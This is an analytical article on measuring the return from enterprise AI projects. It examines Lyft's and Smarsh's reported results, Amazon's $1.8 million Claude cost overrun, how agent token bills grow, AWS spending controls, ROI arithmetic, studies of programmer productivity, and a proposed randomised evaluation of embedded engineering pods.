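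Lyft probably measured the 87% once and repeated it, since an average is unlikely to stay exactly the same for ten months while the company adds new agents and, by its own count, drivers' use of the system grows by 70%. Jason Vogrinec, an executive vice-president at Lyft, said in December 2025 that the intent agent was one of several the company had deployed that year, according to Kazuya's transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. If Lyft did deploy it in 2025, the agent had been running for at most five weeks when the company first published the 87%. The Innovation Center may well have made support faster, but the 87% is poor evidence of how much.

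### How many of Lyft's cases the number covers

Vogrinec said that the average resolution time had fallen from 16 minutes to less than three, and that some cases used to take three days. An 87% cut from 16 minutes leaves about two, so the figures agree. The 16-minute average is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account, because somebody who waited half an hour for an agent can't have had the problem solved in 16 minutes. Lyft may start timing only when an agent picks up the case, or the two figures may come from different periods.

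About 55% of interactions now end without a human agent, according to Vogrinec. Ameena Gill, Lyft's vice-president of safety and customer care, likewise told CX Dive that the system solves more than half of issues immediately and forwards the rest to specialists. The forwarded issues include safety incidents and difficult disputes, which people can hardly settle in two or three minutes, so the new average probably leaves out many of them.

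This could make a large difference. Suppose that easy cases, 55% of the total, used to take 8 minutes each and hard ones took 26, for an average of about 16. If the assistant cut the easy cases to 2 minutes and left the hard ones unchanged, comparing its 2 minutes with the old average of 16 would give a reduction of 87%. But the easy cases would take only 75% less time, and the average for all cases would fall by about a fifth, to just under 13 minutes. Lyft has not published separate times for easy and hard cases, which would show how close this example is to the truth.

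Lyft also made support easier to find in its app, which probably brought in more simple questions from people who would previously have given up. Simple questions lower the average even if nothing else changes. According to All Global News' *Lyft's AI Customer Assistant Powered by Anthropic's Claude*, Lyft counts an issue as resolved when the customer tells the chatbot it is. If that is right, the average may leave out drivers who close the app in frustration.

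Lyft could have avoided most of these difficulties with a comparison group, for instance by leaving a random tenth of drivers on the old menus for a month. Vogrinec said the company skipped internal trials and immediately tested the assistant on drivers with real problems, which he considered the only way to find out whether it worked. That was probably a good way to improve the assistant quickly, but it doesn't separate the assistant's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

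The financial claim is even vaguer. Elyse Hovanesian, who leads Lyft's AI products for support, told Anthropic that Claude had saved the company "millions", which it reinvested in training its support agents. Neither company has published a calculation, but the amount is plausible. If the assistant handles 3,000 requests a day without human help, and each would have taken $3 worth of an agent's time, it saves about $3.3 million a year. That would be an excellent return if Lyft had spent $500,000 on the model, its own engineers and any outside help, but a poor one if it had spent $5 million.

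### Smarsh and Caylent's embedded engineers

Smarsh, which has nearly 500 engineers, wanted AI to help its own programmers write and test code without losing its controls over software changes. Its customers include large financial institutions that want to know how those controls work.

Caylent placed a pod of FDEs with Smarsh's engineers, and AWS and the Innovation Center also took part. They built a shared platform on Bedrock that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI. The platform gives every agent Smarsh's coding standards and security rules, and records what the agent did and how many tokens it used. Product managers can use it to draft requirements, and engineers can have it write code, tests and documentation. Caylent reports results for the first year but not how long the pod stayed.

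| Measure | Result that Caylent reports |
|---|---|
| Engineering and product staff's time | $5–10 million freed in the first year |
| Defects that escape testing | 15–40% lower rate |
| Test coverage (the share of code that automated tests run) | 15–30% improvement |
| Time from starting a change to releasing it | 25% reduction, projected |

Caylent does not explain how it calculated the $5–10 million. It most likely estimated the hours that staff saved and multiplied them by what those hours cost. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, 500 of them cost $100 million, and the claimed amount is 5–10% of that. This would mean each engineer saved two to four hours in a 40-hour week, which is believable and even modest for AI coding tools in 2026. The true share would be lower, because Caylent's figure also includes product staff.

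Smarsh put the saved time into other work, so it presumably paid roughly the same salaries as before and didn't necessarily end the year with $5–10 million more in cash. The time could be worth much more than $10 million if engineers used it to finish a product that customers wanted, or nothing if they spent it in meetings or on features that nobody uses.

Haranas reported only the top of each range in October 2026. The $5–10 million became "up to $10 million" and, later in the same article, an "AI ROI" that had reached $10 million. The reduction in escaped defects went from 15–40% to 40%. The $10 million can't be a return on investment, because it leaves out the cost. If Smarsh spent $2 million on the pod, the tokens and its own staff's time, its ROI would be 150% at the bottom of Caylent's $5–10 million range and 400% at the top. If it spent $6 million, the project would have lost money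 at the bottom of the range.

The drop in escaped defects is the most useful of the technical results because these faults reach customers. The wide range, 15–40%, may reflect differences between teams. Test coverage can rise without any improvement in the software, because a test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. Caylent says Smarsh's teams went from about 20% coverage to almost 100% in a single day, work that used to take weeks. That shows how fast AI can write tests, but not how many faults the tests catch. The 15–30% improvement in coverage is also ambiguous. Starting from 50%, coverage would reach 65–80% if the improvement is in percentage points, but only 57.5–65% if it is relative to the starting level.

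The embedded engineers' share of the saving is also unclear. Caylent attributes the saving to Smarsh's "AI investment", which presumably includes the coding tools as well as the pod. Many software companies bought Claude Code or a similar tool during those months without hiring Caylent. Smarsh's strict rules may have made outside help more valuable there than elsewhere, and Blake Sherwood, a senior technologist at the company, called the support "essential". To measure the pod's contribution, Smarsh could have given some teams only the coding tools and compared them with teams that also had the pod.

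Caylent should be able to provide better evidence than this. Its *Agentic Engineering & Enablement* promises to set measures of success before work begins and to track productivity and quality. Val Henderson, Caylent's chief executive, told Haranas that Smarsh knew what it wanted to achieve in its budget and its profit and loss. If the two companies followed that approach, they have targets and a baseline they could publish.

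Many more customers may soon depend on Caylent's figures. It plans to move another 200 of its architects and engineers into FDE roles, on top of the 125 it has, and Henderson expects about a third of the company to fit the FDE model within a year. Most of this growth will come from retraining, for which Caylent has built its own training and badge programme. Caylent's *Anthropic Consulting & Engineering* describes an Anthropic practice aimed at companies whose token bills keep rising while nobody can name a business result. Like AWS's Julia White, Henderson advises customers to rework their processes instead of adding AI to existing ones. She argues that results take even longer without this rework. Caylent's account doesn't compare Smarsh's results with those of similar companies that only added the tools, so it doesn't show whether Smarsh's experience supports her argument.

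### Which results an outsider could check

Fantasy AI is the easiest to test. A subscriber could ask it which of two players to use in 200 different cases, write down the answers before Sunday's games, and count how often its pick scored more. The subscriber could then compare that count with the results of a free ranking for the same pairs. This would test the advice better than the analysts' approval does, but it wouldn't show how much the assistant earned for the NFL. The league's launch dates are also public, but the June 2025 start of the eight weeks is based on statements from Band and AWS. Only the NFL and AWS can count NFL IQ's visitors exactly.

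A Lyft driver can time a support request today, but only Lyft has the records from before it introduced the assistant. To check the 87%, an outsider would need the times for all cases, including those that went to people, from comparable months before and after the change. Checking Smarsh's results would require its defect records, its staff's time estimates and the bill for the project. Of the three customers, only Lyft and Smarsh are said to have saved money, and an outsider can't check either amount.

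## Amazon's own $1.8 million Claude project that failed

Vendors choose which customer projects to publicise, so they rarely mention failures. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a failed project at Amazon after reviewing the company's internal discussions. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, credits the newspaper with the story and says the case came up at an internal meeting.

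An Amazon team used Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-priced models, to match information about authors with product listings. This is hard because, for example, two novels might both list their author as "J. Smith", and the store has to decide whether a reader who clicks on the name should see both. The team spent $1.8 million and ran 860% over budget, and the system failed. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and press accounts don't explain how it was discovered.

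TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) describes two smaller overruns. A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs. A project to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000, which went unnoticed for more than two weeks. Senior engineers at the meeting called such errors "catastrophically expensive" and said that similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap".

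### The budget behind the 860%

The budget can be calculated from the two published figures. It was about $188,000 if spending exceeded it by 860%, which would make spending 9.6 times the budget, or about $209,000 if spending was 860% of the budget.

TechSpot reported that spending "exceeded the original budget by 860%", which supports a budget of $188,000. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* also supports that figure, describing an 860% increase over the allocated budget. But Tom's Hardware also refers to cost overruns of $1.8 million. If that was only the excess, the budget would again be about $209,000 and the total about $2 million.

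Spread evenly over five months, $1.8 million is about $12,000 a day, so the team would have used up a $188,000 budget in about 16 days. The delivery project's $134,000 over just over two weeks is just under $10,000 a day. If these averages are roughly right, the two projects lost money at similar rates, and the main difference was how long it took someone to notice.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon said in an internal presentation that it was "experimenting, learning and improving how we use it". It also objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" and presenting them as business as usual. According to TechSpot, Amazon's engineers were working on automatic limits and better real-time tracking of spending.

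The sums are small for Amazon, which takes in $1.8 million about every 80 seconds, based on the quarterly revenue of $181 billion that Tom's Hardware gives. The description "isolated" is harder to accept, because 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked material from half a dozen companies, including Amazon. Amazon had also run an internal leaderboard that rewarded employees for using more tokens. It shut the leaderboard down after employees gamed it, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

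Other companies with strong engineers have had similar trouble. Uber's own embedded engineers cut some finance tasks from hours to minutes, but the company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports that the budget was only for Claude Code, and that Uber then capped employees' use.

### How an agent's bill grows

A chatbot usually calls the model once per user message, while an agent calls it at every step of a task. Le Fil IA's *Gérer les coûts d'Amazon Bedrock de bout en bout* (2026) explains that each call carries a larger context. The customer pays on every call for the whole context, which is everything the model reads before responding, including its instructions, the data it has fetched and the record of what it has done so far.

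Suppose the hypothetical retailer's refunds agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, 200 of which the model writes. Assume the long-standing list prices for Sonnet models of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Many services also offer prompt caching, which stores text the model has already read so that rereading it costs less. Haranas (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads* that Ryan Ries of the AWS partner Mission Cloud puts the saving at up to 90% on repeated system prompts (an agent's standing instructions). The last column applies the same discount to everything the agent rereads and excludes any charge for storing it.

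| Steps | Tokens read in total | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | $0.47 | $0.12 |
| 50 | 1,725,000 | $5.33 | $0.83 |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | $18.15 | $2.38 |

Without caching, a task that takes ten times as many steps costs about 39 times as much. The retailer would pay about $2,300 to handle a day's 5,000 refunds in ten steps each. If 1% of them got stuck and took 100 steps, the bill would rise by 38%.

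Agents often get stuck retrying something that doesn't work. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that retries a failing tool all night and uses up its token budget. Each request is legitimate, so checking requests one at a time would not reveal the problem. The cost multiplies if the agent can start other agents, because each has its own context to read and can get stuck too. Ten of these agents taking 100 steps each would cost more than $180.

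An ordinary program can also repeat a mistake all night, but ten hours on a server that rents for ten cents an hour wastes only a dollar. An agent that sends a 100,000-token request every ten seconds for ten hours would spend $1,080 at the assumed price. The agent also has no natural stopping point, because a model can nearly always produce another plausible attempt, so someone has to set a limit on steps, time or money.

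Amazon's author-matching project may not have gone wrong in this way. Neither TechSpot nor Tom's Hardware identifies the technical fault, and a bulk job can go over budget without any agent. If each listing took 2,000 tokens to read and 100 to answer, it would cost three-quarters of a cent. The $188,000 budget would cover 25 million listings, and $1.8 million would cover 240 million. A setting that made the system keep reprocessing listings it had already matched could account for the difference.

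### What AWS already sold

Constantin points out that Amazon overspent while AWS was selling batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models, and argues that these would have caught the problem. That probably overstates what they could do, because they lower the price of the work but don't alert anyone when there is far too much of it. Even if they had halved the bill, Amazon would still have spent $900,000, nearly five times its budget.

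A spending alert would have been more useful. AWS Budgets could already send one, though the alert doesn't block anything, according to KodeKloud's *Cost Control and Security for AI Workloads on AWS*. Records of which user or program had spent the money arrived 24 to 48 hours after the spending. At $12,000 a day, that delay would have cost Amazon at most $24,000, so slow records can't explain why the spending continued for five months.

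AWS also sells a service that automatically looks for unusual spending. On 19 August, about three weeks after the story appeared, AWS extended it to Claude and other outside developers' models on Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Until then, the service could warn a customer's team about odd storage costs but not about a runaway Claude job. AWS may have planned the change long before the story.

Customers who wanted a hard spending limit could build one. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how the software company Jamf built its own. Jamf's system reads the logs of calls to Bedrock, multiplies each user's tokens by the published prices and compares the result with that person's limit every 15 minutes. A job losing $12,000 a day would lose about $125 between checks.

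### Bedrock Gateway and smart routing

On 1 December 2026, at re:Invent, AWS announced a ready-made version of such a limit, called Amazon Bedrock Gateway. Goldstuck (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent* that Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said he had seen customers pause promising agent projects because they couldn't be confident about the cost. Although AWS earns money from tokens, it has a commercial reason to offer a limit, because customers who trust it may put more agents into production.

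The gateway sits between the customer's software and the model. An administrator gives each user or group a dollar budget and decides which models they may use. The gateway checks the budget before it passes on a request, and the administrator can set it to send an alert or block further requests. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) adds that a budget can also apply to an IAM role, an identity with set permissions that a program can use. Teams can raise their limits, but AWS logs every change. For agents that run on AWS's AgentCore service, the gateway also estimates the cost of each agent and session, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026).

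This gives an agent the stopping point it lacks. A budget contains the damage from retries, growing contexts and extra agents alike, because it limits total spending whatever the cause. But it doesn't make any of them less likely, and it works well only if the customer divides up the budgets sensibly. If the refunds agent shares a role with five other programs, one faulty program could use up the money for all six. A hard limit can also stop useful work. If refunds triple after Christmas, an agent with a fixed budget might shut down on 28 December, when the retailer needs it most.

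AWS's second tool, smart routing, estimates how difficult each request is and sends it to a suitable model within one family. An agent might use an expensive model to diagnose a software fault and a cheaper one to make the routine changes. Customers can run the tool in "shadow mode" to compare its choices with their real traffic before they rely on it. *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (AWS, 2025) describes an earlier version that chose between two models. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune in July that companies were already shifting towards cheaper open-source models.

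*AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* (何, 2026) reports that routing cut costs by 40% to 50% in benchmark tests, compared with sending every request to the strongest model in the family. Amazon's author-matching team used Sonnet, which isn't Anthropic's strongest model, so it would probably have saved less. Routing also doesn't address the other causes. An agent can still get stuck in a loop on a cheaper model, and people might take even longer to notice the problem because the bill would be lower.

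In early December both tools were in gated preview, which meant customers needed AWS's approval to use them. A $188,000 limit that blocked further requests would have saved Amazon's team about $1.6 million. The team would still have lost the $188,000, because a spending limit doesn't measure whether the matches are any good.

### Why skilled engineers did not prevent it

Amazon employs the engineers who built Bedrock, so it had more expertise available than almost any customer could hire. The project seems to have lacked someone to compare the bill with the budget. That may have been difficult, since a senior employee told the Financial Times that it was hard to work out what anything involving AI cost. The leaderboard probably added to the problem by making high token use look like an achievement.

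Engineers who watch costs closely can catch such faults early, as the team behind the NFL's fantasy football assistant did when it caught a 1.3-million-token answer. An AWS pod could do the same for the retailer's refunds agent, which is a good reason to bring one in.

But a pod normally leaves after about 45 days, and Amazon's overrun lasted more than three times as long. If the refunds agent started to loop a week after the handover, the retailer's own staff would have to notice. So before the pod leaves, the retailer should set a spending limit and assign a named employee to check the bill every week, neither of which takes much engineering skill.

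Amazon's complaint about cherry-picking is partly fair. Journalists tend to pick the most expensive failures, much as vendors showcase their best customers. If Amazon had run 100 projects with budgets of $188,000 and only this one had overrun, it would have spent 8.6% more than planned, and gains from the other 99 could easily have covered that. If ten had overrun as badly, the overspend would have been 86%.

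The project may have failed because the listings contained too little information or the team wrote poor instructions, so the failure also doesn't show that Claude was unsuited to matching authors. A survey by the data software company Cloudera, which 何 cites, found that 89% of companies had scaled back or redesigned AI projects because of cost. This suggests cost problems are common, but some of the redesigned projects may have turned out well. Amazon claims that these cases are isolated, and it could support this by publishing how many AI projects it has run and how many stayed within budget.

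## How to tell whether an engagement paid for itself

A spending limit can keep a failed project from costing as much as Amazon's did, but a project can stay within budget and still lose money. To tell whether an engagement paid off, a customer needs to know whether the AI system brings in more than it costs and whether the embedded engineers made enough difference to justify their price. The answers can differ, since the hypothetical retailer's refunds agent might be very profitable even though the retailer's own staff could have built it almost as fast without a pod.

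Companies often can't tell which part of their AI spending produced the return. Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reported that Deloitte found some firms finally getting a return on AI but still lacking insight into what works.

### The formula and what to compare

Both answers use the same formula:

ROI = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

The retailer needs different counterfactuals, or accounts of what would have happened otherwise, to judge the refunds agent and the pod. For the agent, it should compare its costs with what they would have been if staff had kept handling refunds. Last year's costs are only a rough guide to that, because the refunds desk might have become faster anyway, for instance with a better web form. For the pod, the retailer should compare the result with what it would have achieved with the same AI model and software but no pod. Its own engineers might have built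 a worse agent, or an equally good one six months later.

An invented example shows how much the answer can vary. A pod of six engineers works at the retailer for 32 working days at $2,000 each per day, which costs $384,000. Two of the retailer's employees work with the pod full-time, and their time costs $51,200 at $100 an hour. Running and maintaining the agent costs $250,000 a year, so the first-year total is $685,200.

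The agent saves 20,000 staff hours a year, roughly the work of eleven full-time employees. Each hour costs the retailer $60 in pay, benefits and overheads, so the saving is worth up to $1.2 million. If the retailer puts every saved hour to use, its first-year ROI is 75%.

A company puts a saved hour to use when it pays for less overtime, leaves a vacancy unfilled, or gives staff other work worth what they earn. As at Smarsh, saved time doesn't necessarily turn into money. If the retailer uses 40% of the saved hours, the benefit is $480,000 and the ROI is minus 30%. The retailer breaks even if it uses 57%.

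| Share of saved hours put to use | First-year ROI if the retailer pays for the pod | First-year ROI if the vendor pays for the pod | Two-year ROI if the retailer pays for the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 298% | 157% |
| 60% | 5% | 139% | 54% |
| 40% | −30% | 59% | 3% |
| 25% | −56% | about 0% | −36% |

The last column assumes that the agent works just as well in its second year. A longer period favours the project because the retailer pays for the pod only once, so anyone quoting an ROI should give the period too. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026), large firms are increasing their AI spending despite a payback period of five to six years. The retailer would probably have to rebuild parts of its agent within that time, because the agent was built around 2026 models.

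These figures all describe the agent. To work out the return on the pod, suppose the retailer's own engineers could have built an equally good agent for $150,000 of their time, but would have launched it six months later. The pod and the staff who worked with it cost $285,200 more than that, at $435,200, and give the retailer six extra months of the agent. If the retailer uses all the saved hours, those months are worth $475,000 after running costs, a 67% return on the extra $285,200.

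If the retailer's engineers would have been only three months slower, the extra months are worth $237,500 and the return on the pod is minus 17%, even though the agent's first-year ROI is still 75%. In this example, the pod has to bring the launch forward by about sixteen weeks to pay for itself. A retailer can credit the pod with the agent's full value if its own engineers would never have finished. That may well be the case at a regional firm with three programmers, but probably not at Uber, whose own engineers did this kind of work in two-week stints.

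### Why a subsidised engagement can mislead

If AWS pays for the pod and the retailer still uses only 40% of the saved hours, the retailer's first-year cost falls to $301,200. Its ROI rises from minus 30% to 59%, although the same agent saves the same number of hours.

The 59% is a real return for the retailer, which ends the year $178,800 better off, but it is misleading as a prediction for another project. If the retailer relies on it and orders a second, identical system at full price, it will lose $205,200 on that system in the first year. A competitor that reads about the 59% in a case study and then hires a pod at its own expense could make the same mistake.

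Vendors do offer such help, as AWS does with part of its $1 billion. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, said in August that the company's $100 million for partners was paying for things like a customer investment fund and proofs of concept with customers (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*). He wanted customers to see that Anthropic was prepared to invest alongside its partners. The money also reduces a customer's risk of trying something new.

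To account for this help, a customer can calculate the ROI twice, once with what it paid and once with the full price of everything it received. It can use the first figure to decide whether to accept the offer and the second to decide whether to repeat the engagement. Vendors could easily publish both figures in their case studies, because they know what the work cost them.

### Business measures instead of token counts

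AWS has argued that customers should judge AI by business results. Colleen Aubrey, its senior vice-president of applied AI solutions, says in *Forget tokens* (Knight, 2026) that business leaders care about the numbers they have always followed, such as customer satisfaction, the share of problems resolved and inventory turns (how often a company sells and replaces its stock). She says leaders should define the problem and how they will measure success before they start.

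Aubrey also described a group of AI agents that reviewed code at a rate of roughly 50 reviews every hour, but kept posting questions for staff to answer on Slack, a workplace chat service. That hour would look productive by a count of reviews or tokens, but it may not have been once you include the time staff needed to answer the questions.

Her argument is sound, because tokens are a cost and an agent stuck in a loop uses plenty of them. The advice also runs somewhat against AWS's interest, since AWS sells the tokens. Amazon still cites Bedrock's token volume when it reports to investors.

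A business measure is only a start, though. Lyft's 87% was one, and it was still difficult to interpret. Aubrey's example is Flybuys, an Australian loyalty programme with more than 10 million members, which cut its customer service costs by 24% while adding 500,000 members. If membership grew by about 5%, the cost per member fell by about 28%, which is far more informative than a token count. To calculate a return, Flybuys would have to subtract everything it spent on the change and estimate how its costs would have changed anyway. It would also have to check that members were still getting their problems solved.

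### What independent studies of programmers found

Researchers have not yet published a good independent study of embedded engineers. The closest evidence comes from the detailed work records of programmers who started using AI coding tools.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target.

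The whole increase can't be attributed to AI, because other things changed at the company over the same months. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, and the early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. He and his co-authors therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in each developer's output after starting with AI to the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that output at the April 2026 level of AI use was 1.46 times what it had been, compared with 2.09 times in the raw figures. Other versions of the method put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%, and the lowest of these estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

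A manager who just compared the two years would have credited AI with a 109% gain, more than twice the 46% in the researchers' main estimate. A customer that compares its costs before and after a pod's visit could make the same mistake.

The gain also took months to build up. When a developer first used AI, their output rose by about 12%. It kept growing and had doubled after about nine months. A check on the last day of a 45-day engagement could miss most of such a gain and make the project look worse than it is.

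Tokens were part of the cost of the gain. The company's average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. But $856 is about 5% of the monthly cost of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, so the tools could pay off even if the additional pull requests were worth much less than the old ones.

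The effect on the reviewers is more worrying, because each one had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests quality held up for a while. But some faults take years to cause trouble, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure whether customers wanted the features. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and put no limit on token use.

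Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase with all the AI tools they studied |
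|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects a developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

They also examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch hadn't increased. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data.

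Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value close to zero means the work needs both in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose the retailer's agent prepares 5,000 refund decisions a day, but a manager has to approve each one and can review only 2,000. A faster agent wouldn't get more refunds processed until the retailer changed the approval step.

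This is one of the better arguments for sending engineers to the customer. Someone who sits near the refunds desk can see that the manager is the bottleneck and suggest that she check only the large or unusual refunds. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports similar advice from Demirer, who tells companies to look for places where people spend too much time. The study can't show whether pods do this well. It also leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, which is what pods usually work on.

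### What companies say they have gained

Surveys in 2026 differed widely on companies' returns from AI. In the Wharton School's annual study with the research firm GBK Collective, 80% of business leaders reported a positive return, but only 28% called it strongly positive (Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). In a PwC survey, 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI (TechCentral.ie's *PwC*, January 2026).

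*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully drawn sample. It surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. In the American and British panels, staff recruited people by telephone, confirmed their identities and paid them nothing, which helps to keep out impostors. About 69% of the firms were using AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

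The answers are compatible. If the retailer has sales of $2 billion a year, a refunds agent that saves $1.2 million saves the equivalent of 0.06% of sales. Its head of customer service could report an excellent return while its finance chief reported no effect on the company's productivity, and both would be honest. A survey of whole companies can therefore miss many good projects. It is a better test of the larger claim that AI is already transforming business, and most of these firms had seen no such transformation by January 2026.

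*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in May and June said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. One in five said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of running costs.

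Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's top 6% had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others, and the top group was twice as likely to have a defined way of measuring the results. This fits the advice that AWS and Caylent give, but it is weak evidence for it, because the group contains only 92 respondents and a well-run company probably does all these things and also makes more money. The Wharton study found that 35% of departments that measure growth report strong returns, compared with 13% of those that measure only efficiency. Here too, the measuring may not explain the returns, because a department that is already growing has more reason to measure growth.

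Nearly all these figures are also opinions. Finance chiefs in a survey by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Baslandze, Edwards and Graham measured productivity and found smaller gains than the executives perceived. John Graham of Duke told Fortune (2026) that the finance chiefs might be optimistic, but he thought the gap arose mainly because revenue takes time to follow.

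The size of the reported gain somewhat supports the optimism explanation. The median firm in the survey had revenue of $46 million and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026. A 1.8% gain would have given it about $830,000 in extra sales for a very small outlay. However, the 1.8% is an average, and firms that spend far more may have raised it.

People can also misjudge how fast they work. Dubach describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The misjudgement is still a good reason for the retailer to time its refunds instead of asking staff whether the agent helps.

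### The claim that 95% of pilots returned nothing

The 95% figure from MIT's NANDA initiative is also from 2025. The researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and reviewed 300 publicly disclosed AI deployments. They wrote that 5% of companies' AI pilots were producing millions in value, while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. They also wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The findings briefly sent AI stocks down, according to Gizmodo.

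The two statements describe different things. A pilot that saved $300,000 would have some return, though not millions. A pilot can also show no measurable effect because nobody measured it, which is likely for a small trial that ran for a few months. An organisation may still have made money on one pilot even if its other nine were useless.

The sample also has problems. Companies chose which deployments to announce, so the public ones can't represent all pilots, and 150 interviews are too few to support a precise percentage for business as a whole. The figure was a fair warning in 2025 that many pilots produced no useful results. It is a poor baseline for AWS's 2026 engagements, because AWS would look successful by comparison even if its pods added very little.

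### How a fair-looking comparison can go wrong

Customers that get a pod differ from those that don't, because AWS looks for companies that have finished experimenting. Suppose 60% of these well-prepared companies would get an agent into production without help, compared with 20% of the others. If AWS sends pods only to the well-prepared companies, it can report a success rate three times as high as everyone else's even if the pods make no difference.

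Publicity makes the selection bias worse. Corfield told Millward that Anthropic assesses its partners partly by whether they have customer stories to share publicly. Partners therefore have good reason to look for customers who are likely to succeed and happy to talk about it.

Some customers call for help when things are at their worst. The retailer might hire a pod in January, when Christmas returns have overwhelmed the refunds desk. The queue would be shorter by April even without the engineers, so the retailer should compare April with the previous April rather than with January.

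A new project also gets unusual attention, which can inflate its early results. Senior managers ask about it every week, staff know they are being measured, and six outside engineers fix every fault within hours. Demirer and colleagues found a similar early spike when they applied their method to two coding products that don't contain AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro made 137% more commits than expected in the first week, but the increase later disappeared. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 413% more in the first week, but the increase later settled at about 23%. People seem to take up a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway. The spikes faded within about five weeks, which is shorter than a standard AWS engagement, so the customer should exclude the first weeks of use when it calculates the benefit.

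The AI tools in the same study kept much more of their effect. Agents that work alongside the programmer still raised commits by 109% after 21 to 30 weeks. For agents that work alone, the gain fell from 85% in the first ten weeks to 34%.

Gains can also fade because the pod has left. The retailer may change its returns policy without anyone updating the knowledge graph, or the employee who learned to maintain the agent may take another job. In the invented example, suppose the retailer uses every saved hour but the savings halve after six months. Its first-year ROI falls from 75% to 31%, but a case study based on the first three months would still show 75%.

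It is hard to predict which way a project will go. In a study by He and colleagues, developers got more out of AI the longer they used it, and the retailer's staff might too. Forrester suggests checking a company's independence after two years by counting the provider's engineers in the building and then the company's own. If the agent still works only because AWS's people keep coming back, the retailer should include their fees in the agent's cost.

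### A test that AWS could run

Companies can avoid most of these problems by starting comparable projects at different times. AWS is well placed to do this because it doesn't have enough engineers to meet demand. Some customers have to wait anyway, so AWS could choose the order at random without treating anyone unfairly.

AWS could recruit 160 companies that meet its usual conditions and want to automate similar work, such as refunds or insurance claims. It would divide them at random into four groups of 40. All the companies would get the same models, software and credits on the first day. The first group would also get its pods then, and the other three would get theirs after five, ten and fifteen months, respectively.

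The important comparison comes after thirteen and a half months. If each engagement takes 45 days, the first group's pods will have been gone for a year by then, the second group's for seven months and the third group's for two, while the fourth group will not have had any. Comparing the groups on the same date removes the effect of better AI models, which every company will have by then, and shows whether the gains last.

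Suppose the cost of handling a case has fallen by 30% in the first group and by 12% in the fourth, which had the software but no pod. The pods would account for about 18 percentage points of the reduction, rather than the full 30% that a simple before-and-after comparison would credit to them. Each company could then put its share of that saving into the ROI formula, along with the full price of the pod.

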